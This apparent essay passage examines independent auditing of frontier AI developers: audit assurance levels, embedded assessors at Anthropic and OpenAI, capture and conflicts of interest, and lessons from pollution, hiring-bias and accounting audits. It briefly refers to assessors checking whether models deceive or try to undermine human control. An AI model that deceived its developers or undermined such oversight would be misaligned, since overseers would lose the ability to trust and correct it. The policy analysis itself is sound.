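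| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks or months, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several systems for months, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
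| AAL-3, high | All models and their weights, any decision and any relevant employee, for years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, including the chips | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new cyberattacks. That result gives little information about the company's other models or whether its staff follow its written procedures. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it is testing is the one customers use. These checks can expose carelessness or selective reporting of favourable results.

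AAL-2 auditors still assume that the company is honest, as PIP's certifier did. They also depend on samples. If a company made 200 exceptions to its safety rules last year and one of them hid a serious problem, an auditor who reads 20 of the files at random has a 10% chance of reading that one.

Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels out of reach when they wrote. An AAL-3 auditor has to rule out large undisclosed training runs by comparing the computing power the company had with the work in its records, the kind of check that would have exposed PIP. Nobody yet has a dependable way to do this at the scale of a large AI company. Auditors also need to examine model weights without creating a new opportunity to steal them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both parties during a test, but only on small systems outside production.

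An AAL-4 audit would have to hold up against a rich company determined to cheat. It would need checks built into the hardware, surprise inspections and several audit teams that don't rely on one another. The estimated dates for both levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

An AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, according to a very rough estimate in the same proposal. METR used $400,000 of model time to analyze the Hugging Face incident alone, so thorough audits may cost more than these estimates. Several of the proposal's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably be paid to do some of these audits.

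### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Anthropic opened its offices first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

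A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with narrower assignments.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
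| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks, and approves each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what it received. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

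The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because OpenAI's two incidents started in such models. If Transluce finds a problem in one, it may tell the committee, but the public can read only its findings about models already on sale.

Apollo Research can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These terms work tolerably well when an employee says that the company skipped a test, because Apollo can look for the missing results. But they work badly when an employee says that a manager discouraged people from writing their worries down, because there may be no record for Apollo to check.

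Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise.

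### Closeness and capture

The argument for embedding evaluators is that some dangers arise long before an auditor would normally see a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An outsider who sees only a finished model also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover all its internal uses, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

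An assessor with privileged access can still criticise the company that grants it, as METR has done with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

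Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind such findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, so the public has METR's word as well as Anthropic's. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is secret. If two assessors reached opposite conclusions, other researchers couldn't work out which one had made a mistake.

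Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

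Amodei compared embedded assessors with the supervisors who work inside large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because their authority comes from law. Even that authority hasn't always kept them independent. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. He found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one told him that regulatory capture had set in within three weeks on the job.

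Larger samples support the same conclusion. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had audited the factory before, and also if the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit. These are correlations, and some factories may have improved between visits, but the findings are still a good reason to replace assessors regularly.

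Frequent replacement also has a drawback, because a new auditor may need weeks to understand how a company trains and monitors its models. AAL-3 calls for engagements that last years partly for this reason. A sensible compromise would be to keep the auditing organisation but replace its staff a few at a time. American law similarly requires listed companies to change their lead audit partner every five years, although they can keep the same audit firm.

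### When the audited company chooses and pays

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and finds a fault that the developer wants left out of the report. If the auditor reports the fault, it loses the contract. If it leaves the fault out, it thinks there is a 5% chance that the fault will become public and cost it $5 million in damages and other business. The expected cost of leaving it out is therefore $250,000, a quarter of the annual fee the auditor would lose by reporting it.

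The developer's freedom to choose its auditor makes this worse. If five honest auditors each have an independent 30% chance of approving a doubtful system, a developer that can consult all five and publish only the best result has an 83% chance of getting an approval.

Other income from the same client adds to the pressure. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts that Andersen's audits had not revealed.

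Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include having no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Yet it has hired Accenture, a consultancy that is already the largest user of its programming tool Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. That experience may help, but it comes from the same commercial relationship that makes Accenture's independence doubtful.

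Refusing a fee, as Transluce has done for its pilot, removes only part of the conflict of interest. An assessor may still want to be invited back, and a company could offer to buy the assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from a two-year experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's smoke and waste water and reported the results to the state's pollution board, which could order the plant to close.

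The researchers and the board took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them to continue as before. For the others, they changed the audits in four ways:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. They had independent engineers repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
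4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had been close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and became more truthful only where the new rules applied, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been underreporting it.

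The plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would make the median plant cleaner than about 58% of plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the board once it received accurate readings.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might achieve little if nobody repeated the measurements, because an auditor who no longer needs to please the client might stop making an effort and invent readings instead of taking them.

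### What carries over to AI

Nearly all of this could carry over to a product like LungFlag. Many companies sell programs that read X-rays, and many laboratories could test them. A public body could collect a fee from each developer, pick a laboratory at random and have a second one rerun some of the tests on the same sealed images. LungFlag gives the same answer each time it reads the same image, so the two laboratories' figures should match almost exactly.

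The most advanced general models are harder to audit because there is no agreed measure of whether a model would deceive its developer, whereas chimney smoke can be measured against a legal limit. Two assessors who disagree about a model may honestly differ in method, and paying them to agree could encourage them to copy each other. Cotra similarly thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because the science has no settled methods.

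Random assignment also requires many qualified auditors without conflicts of interest. OpenAI already works with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and METR also works with Anthropic. A lottery among the best-known specialists would therefore often pick one with ties to the company being audited. It might also assign an expert on deception to examine a biological risk.

Central payment is easier to copy. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost even the smallest developers covered by the Illinois audit law only about 0.2% of annual revenue. The state could collect that sum as a levy and pay the auditor itself. Repeat checks are also possible for simple facts, such as whether a promised test took place.

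Plants in Gujarat had reason to fear a bad report because the regulator could act on it. An equally honest report may have much less effect if the assessor can only publish it.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's experience is a warning about audit laws without such a regulator. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

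For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 of the required notices to candidates. These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that replace a human's judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

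New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, the helpline misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32.

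Complaints were unlikely to work well because rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part, just as patients don't know when LungFlag has missed something. The city would have done better to make employers register the tools they use, including those they consider exempt, so that an inspector could check a sample.

### Who is qualified, and who checks the auditors

Access and independence are of little use to an auditor who doesn't understand the system. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. But the people who know most about training advanced models usually work for the companies that train them. They may end up judging former colleagues' work if an auditor hires them straight away, but their knowledge will be out of date if they have to wait two years. Brundage and colleagues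 want such waiting periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, and suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors where it lacks expertise.

The current teams are small. Apollo's six people will spend about two person-years at OpenAI examining training, testing and internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* instead covered several companies in one exercise, which METR plans to repeat periodically. This lets a few experts compare companies, though each participant approved what METR could disclose about it.

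California will register auditors, but a register doesn't show whether they do good work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron's collapse. The overseer would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

The accounting board's inspections show why an overseer is useful. In 2024 its staff found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% a year earlier. They pick many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A serious deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong. The firms inspected are experienced and work to detailed standards, so a new profession of AI auditors would probably do worse.

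Even with an overseer of this kind, American companies still choose and pay their accountants. The Federation of American Scientists has called for an independent clearinghouse for AI evaluations. If such a body also assigned auditors and paid them from a common fund, developers could no longer choose a lenient one. It would have to resist pressure from the companies that supply the money, and it would need enough technical staff to match auditors to systems. It should also publish each assignment and any objection from the developer, since developers could otherwise cite security to reject auditors they dislike.

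### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

The Gujarat figures allow a rough estimate of how little assurance a weak audit can give. Of 100 plants, 59 exceeded the limit for particles, but auditors reported only seven. Even if all seven reports were correct, 52 of the 93 plants that passed were also over the limit, so a pass lowered the chance that a plant was violating it from 59% to 56%. If the reforms cut false passes for this pollutant by 80%, as they did overall, a plant that passed would have about a 20% chance of being over the limit.

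A pass that means so little does harm if somebody relies on it. A hospital that would have tested LungFlag on 200 of its own images might skip the test because the program has a certificate. A court might treat a developer more leniently because it has passed an audit. Lawmakers might also decide that embedded assessors make an audit law unnecessary.

The usual reply is that without audits, the public has only the developer's word. Without METR's May review, for example, nobody outside Anthropic would have had an informed opinion on whether the company's evidence justified its conclusion. Even a limited audit can also leave a useful record of the access a company refused. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason.

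The reply is convincing when the auditor publishes a report that lists what it couldn't see and that gives the developer no legal protection, but much less so when the auditor issues only a pass. If OpenAI turns down a request from Transluce, readers of a published report that mentions the refusal can allow for the gap, but a hospital that sees only a certification mark doesn't know there is one.
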